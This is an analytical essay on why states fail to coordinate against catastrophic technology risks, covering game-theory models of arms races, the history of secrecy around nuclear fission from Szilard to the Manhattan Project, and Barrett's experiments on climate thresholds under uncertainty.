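# Obstacles to international coordination on catastrophic technology risk: forecasting, inclination and mutual trust

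## Three ways international coordination can fail

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Deudney (2024) writes that a nuclear war would be a civilisational catastrophe and that a large one might cause human extinction. Some authors define the risk more broadly, including the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026), whose report on informal diplomacy and AI counts any severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harm to human societies. Its examples are disinformation, socioeconomic disruption, warfare and loss of control over AI systems. The narrower definition is more useful for studying coordination, because a state will usually give up an advantage only to avoid a very large loss.

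International coordination means that states adjust their actions in light of one another's, by treaty or otherwise, to reach a result none can secure alone. Catastrophic risks call for it because they cross borders, so a cautious country can still be harmed by another's recklessness. Caution also benefits countries that contributed nothing to it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, drew the usual economic conclusion that reducing disaster risk is a global public good and that individual nations will tend to underinvest in it.

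People often say that international coordination on catastrophic technology risk is too hard without saying why. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, makes this complaint about AI, where she finds that the common wisdom rests on a vague appeal to geopolitics and arms races. Coordination can fail in at least three ways. Decision-makers may not see a danger in time, or may not agree about it, which is a failure of forecasting. They may see it but judge that acting on it is not worth what they would have to give up, which is a failure of inclination. Or they may be willing to keep an agreement if others did, but doubt that the others will, which is a failure of trust.

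This division sorts causes that different authors stress; no single author proposes it. Ladish, in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, calls dangerous technology "both a coordination problem and an uncertainty problem". He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Ladish points out that even a world that enforced its treaties perfectly could draw a black ball by accident. Rendall, writing about nuclear deterrence in 2022, stresses inclination, arguing that much of the expected harm from nuclear weapons falls on future generations, while the states that now possess them get most of the benefit. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, reports on a 2018 meeting about AI and the great powers at the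 Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies and studies their dangers. The report is organised mainly by who has to coordinate (governments, armed forces, companies) and touches on all three causes. The policy institute Chatham House, in its 2026 diagnosis of AI governance, blames the political economy of AI and rules out a lack of foresight.

### No authority above states

Inside a country, two firms that would both gain from a safety rule can ask a legislature to pass it and a court to enforce it. States have no such authority above them. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the absence of a government over governments, not disorder. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, lists anarchy first among the barriers to enforcing any AI agreement, and adds that international agreements lack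 binding force. The second claim is too strong as a statement of law, because treaties bind the states that ratify them, but nobody can make a powerful state comply. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either measure, and those five are also the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

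A new institution would face the same problem. Duettmann and colleagues warn that the resolutions of a proposed global leadership council on AI safety would have no force unless members had enough incentive to abide by them. So each party to a bargain between states must, by its own reckoning, prefer keeping it to breaking it, given what it expects of the others. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum post that introduces international relations theory to people who study such risks, concludes that we should "work with states as they are".

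### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to build a dangerous technology or to restrain themselves, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. A state that races alone gains an advantage and gets 5. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4. If both race, they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead, so each gets 3. A state that restrains itself while the other races falls behind and gets 2.

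These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Racing yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival shows restraint, and 3 rather than 2 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 3 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

With the danger added, both states face an expected loss of 2 if either one races, which could stand for a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 in a disaster. (*International Races for Risky Technologies*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), uses a fuller model built on this kind of shared risk to study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe.) How the danger changes a state's choice depends on how much of the loss that state takes into account.

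| What the two states do | Payoff to a state that sees no loss | Payoff to a state that counts a quarter of the loss | Payoff to a state that counts the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the other restrains itself | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| It restrains itself, the other races | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A state that does not foresee the loss acts as if it were still in the original game, so it races. If neither state foresees the loss, each expects a payoff of 3 but gets 1.

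A state that knows about the danger may still count only a quarter of the loss because the rest falls on other countries, or on people not yet born, as in Rendall's account of nuclear weapons. It then subtracts only 0.5, finds that racing against a restrained rival yields 4.5 while restraint yields 4, and races. In this example, restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only when a state counts more than half the loss, or more than 1 of the 2, so a government can take a catastrophe fairly seriously and still decline to act.

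Once a state counts the whole loss, restraint becomes the best response to restraint (4 against 3), but racing remains the best response to racing (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable. The state restrains itself only if it trusts the other enough, which with these numbers means thinking the other is more likely than not to show restraint. Seeing the danger clearly gives it no reason to hold back alone, because if the rival races, the loss of 2 happens anyway and the state that held back also falls behind.

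In each column, two identical states can end up racing and getting 1 each when they could have had 4 each. An authority above them could prevent this by imposing a fine of slightly more than 1 on any state that raced. Each state would then do better by showing restraint in every column, whatever its rival did, so the states would need neither a shared forecast nor any trust in each other. Under anarchy there is no such fine, and restraint has to come from forecasting, inclination and trust.

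Writers on AI disagree about which game the real situation resembles. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor has an "overwhelming incentive to defect" once the others hold back. A year earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They start from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the systems, so each side should prefer that nobody races. In the terms of the table, the two papers differ over how much of the loss a state counts.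 Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong for governments that see the danger and count nearly all of the loss. But because it assumes rational states that put survival first, it cannot show that actual governments reason this way.

The example makes two important simplifications. First, it assumes that even the blind states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, because racing is expensive. If a technology promises large profits to everyone, states that see no danger may not want a bargain. Second, the table covers only one round. States that deal with each other for decades can answer cheating with cheating, and that threat partly substitutes for a fine, although it helps less when the first race could bring the disaster.

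### How the obstacles combine

Mutual restraint requires both states to have foresight, inclination and trust at the same time. If one state expects no loss from racing, it will race, and the other's best response is to race too, however well it understands the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as a case where several conditions held together: a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that included financial help for developing countries. The consensus relates to forecasting, and the alternatives and money to inclination. Trust is not on the list, perhaps because cheap substitutes leave little to gain by cheating.

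Removing one obstacle can expose the next. If scientists convince two governments that a loss they had failed to foresee is real, the governments may still give it only a quarter of its full weight and keep racing. If voters then make them give it full weight, they may keep racing because they fear each other. An observer who saw only the racing would conclude that the scientists' warnings and the voters' campaign had achieved nothing, even though each had removed one of the three obstacles.

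One failure can also contribute to the next. The forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises its author's study in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes how people at first disagreed about whether the atomic bomb was an existential threat. By the time they recognised that it was, social arrangements had grown up around the weapon that made it costly and difficult to eliminate. The late forecast made it harder to act, which helped cause the later failure of inclination.

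Distrust makes forecasts worse. Strategic rivalry makes governments less willing to share risk assessments across borders and gives both states and firms reasons to conceal what their systems can do, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the safety technology was, the more trust the two sides needed before they could share it, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Duettmann and colleagues expect that sharing more information will also lead teams to trust each other more. But they warn that if rivals are roughly level, detailed knowledge of each other's capabilities could be disastrous, because each sees a reason to skimp a little more on safety to get ahead.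 Sharing a forecast of danger is therefore safer than sharing news of progress, but a useful risk assessment will often contain both.

Vague forecasts give governments an excuse not to act. Duettmann (2017) recorded in *Artificial General Intelligence* that participants at a 2017 Foresight Institute meeting gave estimates of 0 to 80 years for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. A government that does not want to act can choose the far end of such a range. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) responds with the precautionary principle, which holds that a threat of grave harm can justify action before anyone has proved it, and argues that states that wait for scientific proof about AI may wait until it is too late. This argument should persuade a government that is honestly unsure, but it will do little to sway one that uses the uncertainty as a pretext. Forecasts that sound too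 certain can also do harm, since talk of fixed timelines could, as Duettmann noted, push the relevant actors into fatalism.

Rivalry also directly affects states' inclination to coordinate, by making winning seem more valuable. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state slightly behind a bitter rival is willing to gamble for advantage by cutting corners on safety, while a state facing a milder rival holds off unless it catches up. The Geneva Graduate Institute assumes such links in its case for informal diplomacy, since it expects the same conversations to build trust and bring perceptions of risk closer together.

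### Telling the failures apart

All three failures end in racing, so a race alone does not show which one caused it. The most informative evidence is how a state acts when the other side's restraint is close to certain, for instance because inspectors can go wherever they like. If the state then restrains itself, distrust was the obstacle. If it still races, it lacks either the forecast or the inclination, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

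| Observation | Failure of forecasting | Failure of inclination | Failure of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's private assessments | Omit the danger or dismiss it | Describe the danger and rank other aims above it | Describe the danger and dwell on the rival's likely cheating |
| Its response to better evidence of the danger | Changes course | Little change | Little change |
| Its response to compensation or a cheap substitute | Changes course only for a large offer | Changes course for a modest one | Little change while the rival's conduct stays in doubt |
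| Its response to reliable inspection of the rival | Little change | Little change | Changes course |

In the worked example, a state that counts a quarter of the loss and is sure its rival will hold back would also hold back for any payment above 0.5. A state that is equally sure of its rival but does not foresee the loss would want more than 1. The table assumes one failure at a time. A government with two failures may not respond to any of these changes made alone, so a lack of response is weak evidence about any one failure.

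Governments' public statements are even weaker evidence. A government that simply does not want to make sacrifices has good reason to claim scientific doubt, or to blame a rival it says it cannot trust. Even taken at face value, some statements fit more than one diagnosis. Duettmann and colleagues quote the Trump administration's 2018 announcement of a committee on AI, in which it declined to solve "problems that don't exist" and rejected international commitments "rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios". The administration could have been forecasting that the danger was not real, or refusing to be bound whether or not it was. Actions that require some sacrifice, such as funding precautions or admitting foreign inspectors, are more revealing. But even refusing inspectors is ambiguous, because a state that would gladly keep an agreement may still fear exposing its secrets.

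Distrust can also be correct. A failure of trust in the strict sense requires two states that would both keep the agreement. If the rival would cheat, the obstacle is its inclination, and reassurance would only mislead. According to Ladish, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb knew it could threaten civilisation, but built it because they feared Nazi Germany would do so first. Nazi Germany was unlikely to have kept an agreement, so the obstacle was its inclination rather than a failure of forecasting or trust.

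## Why dangers are foreseen late, or by too few

In the worked example, a state that did not foresee the loss raced and ended up with less than it expected. Real failures of forecasting are more varied. Sometimes nobody sees the danger, or specialists see it but cannot convince decision-makers. Governments may hold different forecasts, so that one prepares for something another thinks remote. And sometimes a government believes a correct warning and starts or joins a race because of it.

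The usual remedy for poor foresight is to get good forecasts to governments sooner. This backfires when a correct warning starts a race, so such warnings are counted here as failures of forecasting.

The early history of nuclear fission contains all four failures. In 1933 no government was considering atomic weapons, and by the end of 1942 the United States had committed to building them. Many of the letters, cables and patents survive, so historians can check who foresaw what, and when.

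### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) gave a general reason why warnings come late. When a technology is new, changing its course is easy, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, economic and social life depends so heavily on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control, and it is now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. More research at the outset does not remove the problem because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up.

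Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions they could reverse, so that they could still control a technology after it matured, rather than try to predict better. That advice suits harms that build up gradually, but it is harder to follow when the first bad outcome could be a catastrophe, because there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

Fission fits the dilemma only in part, because it became hard to control before society depended on it. In early 1939 no industry relied on it, and no reactor or bomb existed. But within about four months of the news of fission, physicists in several countries, including rivals, understood enough that the technology had become very hard to hold back.

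### Rutherford, Szilard and the secret patent

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, rejected the idea of using atomic energy for practical purposes. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* describes Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, walking through London and thinking about the newspaper report of the speech. Rutherford's dismissal shows the first failure, since the most eminent expert available saw no prospect of atomic power, let alone a danger. But his claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. In the wording reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Nuclear Age Begins*, he called the idea "moonshine" only "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge, and he was right on those terms.

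Szilard asked what would happen if physicists found a nucleus that released two neutrons when struck by one. Those two could strike two more nuclei and release four, and so on in a chain reaction. After eighty doublings, a single neutron would have become about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the Soviet physicist Lev Landau is the only other person known to have thought of this before the discovery of fission. He reached the idea in 1934 but did not publish it.

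According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, Szilard applied for a patent in June 1934, and the British Patent Office accepted the application in March 1936 but withheld it from publication at his request. It was published in September 1949. Szilard warned the British government that explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" might be possible. In a 1935 letter to the head of physics at Oxford, he also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's account based on the participants' papers, quotes Szilard's prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

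British physicists responded as Leo Szilard had expected. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and thought secrecy had no place in science. Szilard was a specialist who saw the danger but could not convince anyone with the power to act.

People had good reasons to doubt Szilard in 1934. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that people saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as "kind of a crank". Szilard's patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and it mixed one good idea with several wrong ones. An official who funded every proposal of that quality would have wasted a great deal of money. Szilard failed to convince people partly because the experimental evidence did not yet exist, and more open-minded officials in Whitehall would not have changed that.

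### Fission, and the attempt to keep it quiet

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany split uranium with neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had been doing the same thing since 1934 without recognising it. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested, also in 1934, that nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and, as Ord notes, her paper had little influence. Once physicists understood what was happening, the possibility of a chain reaction was easy to see, and Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all saw it within about a week of each other.

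Not all physicists saw a danger in fission. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Fermi to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought it unlikely that fission would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. New data about neutrons could bring their forecasts closer together but could not resolve their disagreement about what caution required.

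On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was one of the few able to do the decisive experiment. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be very dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and promised to cable if scientists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about the same research and did not mention secrecy at all. Weeks passed with no cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. (Weart dates this note in *Nature* to 16 March and Ord to 18 March. The later date was a Saturday, as was 22 April, when the group's second note appeared, so it is more likely to be the date of the issue.)

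Szilard's group at Columbia University had found the same thing and held its papers back. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them while cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Unlike publication, delay was a reversible choice of the sort Collingridge later recommended. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the most respected physicist in Denmark, doubted that a fission bomb was likely or that secrecy could work, but he went along. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future work.

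Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributed the refusal to one published letter. Weart found more reasons:

- The French thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and expected industrial power first.
- Joliot-Curie believed in the open exchange of science.
- His group needed to publish first to win money for its research.
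- The group could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting.
- A press release had wrongly suggested that an American team had already announced their result.
- They expected copies of any private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

Poor forecasting therefore explains only part of the refusal. The French also did not want to give up priority and funding, and they did not trust other laboratories to hold back. All three obstacles that divide states thus appeared among a few dozen scientists who mostly wished each other well.

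The second French note, on 22 April, estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction in principle. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and the War Office then began a secret project. Weart thinks the note may also have encouraged the Soviet programme.

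Without the refusal, secrecy might have gained months, which could have mattered in 1939, but probably not years. Ord gives evidence that the chain reaction was very easy to discover once fission was known, which is hard to reconcile with two other accounts. Weart writes that Szilard and his friends came "within an inch of success". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, published a case study of Szilard by Katja Grace, and the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that the French publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes.

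### Rival estimates

Szilard next turned to governments and persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable", though "much less certain" than a chain reaction, and reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The letter did not reach Roosevelt until mid-October, after war had broken out in Europe (editors' note to *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, 1939).

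Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, which achieved little. Szilard had reached the president but still had not convinced the officials who controlled the money. According to Ord's figures, the American programme spent $15 million in roughly its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

One cause of the delay was that nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. Estimates differed by a factor of many thousands, and opinions also differed on whether a bomb was practical.

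| Source of the figure | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, Paris, May 1939 | Probably ordinary uranium | 44 tons, or 13 with a neutron reflector |
| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Uranium-235 | About a pound |
| British MAUD committee, July 1941 | Uranium-235 | 10 kg |
| The Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | Uranium enriched to 80% uranium-235 | 64 kg, more than it strictly needed |

(Ord describes Perrin's figure as an estimate for uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits most readily. But Weart writes that nobody had yet seriously considered isolating that isotope in quantity, so ordinary uranium seems more likely.)

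The low estimate came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, who wrote it up for the British government in March 1940. They reasoned in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could use fast neutrons, so that much of the energy would be released before the material blew itself apart. They had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but the relevant theory was already in print and a German separation plant might escape notice. They believed that no shelter would give effective protection and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Since production would take months, they argued that Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. They also urged secrecy, in case a rumour set a German scientist thinking along the same lines.

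This warning was largely correct, and it recommended a race. But according to a note added in 1994, Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass about 30 times too low because they used a wrong value for how readily uranium-235 splits. They wrote that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build, so an accurate figure might have made the British government slower to act. That figure would still have been far below Perrin's estimate, which was in tons.

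The memorandum led to the MAUD committee, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. At about that time, according to Wellerstein, the American committee thought bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort. The two governments were friendly but held different forecasts. The British report could have reconciled them, but Briggs had filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded several influential Americans of the British view. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took charge of the work and expanded it. By late 1942 the army was running a programme to produce bombs.

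### Secrecy within America, and what it revealed

While governments argued over feasibility, American physicists finally began to withhold results, as Szilard had wanted. Early in 1940 he held back a paper on reactors. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague asked him to keep the result quiet. In May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that suggested a way to make plutonium, the easier route to a bomb. On 15 June, two Berkeley physicists who had not made the connection published the first step of the process Turner had described.

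Protests followed, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a National Research Council committee to propose that journals send him papers on fission before printing them. Editors agreed, and within weeks Breit had a working system of censorship that did not involve the government. He succeeded where Szilard had failed because he had official standing, he needed the consent of scientists in only one country, and France was falling to the German army. Szilard had also noticed that silence was hardest on young physicists without a reputation, and suggested compensating them from a special fund.

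The benefits of secrecy are uncertain. Weart argues that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured carbon wrongly and came to depend on scarce heavy water instead. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that the Germans appear not to have noticed.

Withholding papers could also reveal the work it was meant to hide. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets inferred an American bomb project when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began disappearing from the journals. The more familiar version of this story is about Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist. In early 1942 he looked for Western responses to his own work on fission, found that the subject had vanished from the journals, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet bomb programme. These may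 be two separate episodes. Breit's system began only in June 1940, so anyone drawing the inference that year had just a few months of missing papers to go on. Stalin's government did not depend on the inference either, since a spy had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. But Flerov's reasoning was sound, and through it a precaution against one rival alerted another, which responded by expanding its own programme.

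### Whether better forecasting helped

Szilard's career is evidence against the view that foresight leads to restraint. MIRI credits him with foreseeing the nuclear chain reaction, the enormous power of a bomb based on it, and the bomb's possible role in a war with Germany. These predictions were right or reasonable, and his warning helped to start the American bomb programme.

Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter helped. Popular accounts trace the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, to the letter. Wellerstein told Grace that a similar committee would probably have appeared without it, and that the British report was the turning point. MIRI likewise concludes that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. This seems the better reading, but it does little to strengthen the case for foresight, because the British report also grew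 out of a correct warning by worried physicists, and it sped up the race.

MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, although this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. But he and his colleagues lacked an accurate forecast of their rival's progress. German physicists did not press for a large programme in 1942 and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and America did so little spying on the German project until late in the war, given that fear of it was their main motive for building a bomb. Einstein said afterwards that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing." Ord still considers the decision to race reasonable given what people knew at the time, which seems right.

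A defender of forecasting can reply that Szilard's warning was not a fair test, because he and his allies gave it to only one side, and governments acted on it in wartime. His 1935 plan covered a few friendly countries, and his 1939 plan deliberately excluded the dictatorships. Frisch and Peierls wanted to keep their warning secret from Germany. In the terms of the worked example, these warnings raised a government's estimate of the prize for racing alone. If that prize rises from 5 to 8, even a state that counts the whole shared loss of 2 gets 6 by racing against a restrained rival, and only 4 by holding back. Nobody asked Germany, an unlikely party to any agreement, for restraint in return. Bohr later came closer to a shared warning when he proposed bringing in the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb, but he did not propose this until 1944.

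The reply is good but incomplete. The French note of April 1939 reached every side at once, about four months before the war, and it set off official work in at least two countries. It was hardly a fair test, because it reported a scientific result without proposing restraint and appeared weeks after Hitler had seized the rest of Czechoslovakia. But it suggests that telling everyone is not enough.

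The content of the warning may matter more. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls feared a bomb in German hands, and the obvious answer was to build one first. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, an ally of Szilard's who was by then working on bomb design, raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. This would have endangered every country, whoever exploded the bomb, so building one first would have been no protection. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the programme, later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Further calculations persuaded the physicists that it could not happen, so Compton never had to choose, and his recollection is weak evidence of what he would have done.

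## How uncertainty about the danger changes what states do

Physicists could settle by calculation whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. More often, governments know that a danger exists but not how much restraint would avert it, how bad the disaster would be, or how close their rivals are. These uncertainties affect behaviour differently. Economists have studied uncertainty about the danger mainly in work on climate change, and uncertainty about rivals in models of technology races.

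### A known threshold

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) modelled a group of countries that suffer a catastrophe if their combined cuts to greenhouse gas emissions fall below a threshold. He notes that space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing have similar thresholds.

Suppose ten countries each lose 150 if their total effort falls short of 150 units, and each unit costs 1 to the country that provides it. If each gives 15 units, they just reach the threshold. A country that then stops saves 15 but loses 150, so none gains by stopping. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement", so other countries don't have to punish defectors.

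Doing nothing is also stable. If the other nine countries give nothing, a single country would have to spend 150 to avoid a loss of 150, so it gains nothing by starting. This is an assurance game with ten players, and a treaty can solve it by specifying which of the two outcomes to aim for. Barrett thinks this explains the result of an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which six students with €40 each had to put a total of €120 into a common fund or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of the ten groups succeeded, but unlike governments, the students could not talk to each other.

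### An uncertain threshold

If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 250, the average is still 150, but the incentives change. Within that range, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by 1 in 200. That is worth 0.75 to the country that makes the effort (its potential loss of 150 divided by 200) and 7.5 to all ten countries together. Since a unit costs 1, the ten should raise their total effort to 250, which would cost them 25 each and spare each the loss of 150.

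But each country has an incentive to give nothing. If the other nine give 25 each and one country gives nothing, the total is 225 and the chance of catastrophe is one in eight. That country saves 25, which is more than its expected loss of 18.75. The same reasoning applies at every total within the range, so each country gives nothing and the catastrophe is certain.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though every country sees the danger and fully counts its own loss. More trust would not help, because even a country that was sure the other nine would contribute would do better by contributing nothing. So the obstacle is inclination, but it arises from a gap in what the countries can forecast.

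The width of the range matters more than the presence of uncertainty. In this example, full effort is stable if the range is no wider than 150, which is the loss divided by the cost of a unit. If the threshold lay between 100 and 200, an extra unit would be worth 1.5 to the country that contributed it, and 20 units each would be stable. Research that narrowed the range from 200 to 160 would therefore change nothing, but narrowing it from 160 to 140 would make an agreement possible.

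Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less harm. If the threshold is known to be 150 but the loss could be anything from 50 to 250, a country that stops giving its 15 still brings on a loss of at least 50. Barrett shows that only the average loss matters to countries that care only about expected payoffs. That average still has to be large. In the example with the uncertain threshold, an expected loss above 200 would make each unit worth more than it costs, and full effort would be stable again. Barrett points out that if the loss were unlimited, every country would want to act whatever the others did. He assumes finite losses, so his model does not cover a government that treats human extinction as infinitely bad.

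Barrett's own model has rising costs, so each extra unit of effort costs a country more than the last, and effort also reduces gradual damage. In one of his examples, 20 countries face a threshold of exactly 600. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would lose at least 50, and it is self-enforcing if each would lose about 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650, the loss that justifies full effort by the group rises only to 78. The loss that makes full effort self-enforcing rises to 3,150, by Barrett's formula for each country's best response. (His table gives 9,923, which does not follow from that formula and seems too high, but the direction is the same.)

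### Testing the model on students

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments, and did not know that the game was about climate change. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and contribute them to a common project. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, but every member lost money if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

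Leaving aside a separate fund of €20, with a threshold of 150 chips and a loss of €15, each player ended with €12.50 if everyone gave 15 chips and was €4 down if nobody gave any. Cheap chips alone could not take a group past 100. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip brought an expected €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who had paid €1 for it.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how narrow the range of possible thresholds had to be for groups to succeed. They ran three new treatments with another 300 students and reused two from the earlier experiment. Under the model, groups in this game can succeed only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, so they should be able to succeed when the threshold lies between 145 and 155 but should fail when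 it lies between 140 and 160.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups, out of ten, that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 | 155.5 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 | 112.9 | 46% |
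| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 | 77.2 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 79.9 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference. Both failures with a known threshold and a known loss occurred because one player gave far less than pledged. In the 145 to 155 treatment, the six groups that did not guarantee safety still had at least a 30% chance of it. Among the 40 groups with wider ranges, only four had any chance of safety, at most 20%, and all four fell short of the threshold picked by a computerised wheel.

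The sharp fall between the third and fourth rows is the best evidence for the model, because it came from widening the range of possible thresholds by only ten chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and the loss was known, groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77. Players said afterwards that they had used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

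The model was less accurate about contributions in the prisoner's dilemma. It predicted that people would give nothing, but average contributions were well above zero. Some of these contributions were very cheap, and more than a third of players in the 100 to 200 treatment gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy at the low price. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews experiments of this type, reports that people facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than people facing no threshold. A vague warning may therefore be better than none, even if it does not prevent the disaster.

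### Uncertainty about rivals

Barrett's countries are identical, and none is trying to beat the others. In a race, each side also has to guess how far ahead or behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this uncertainty among teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

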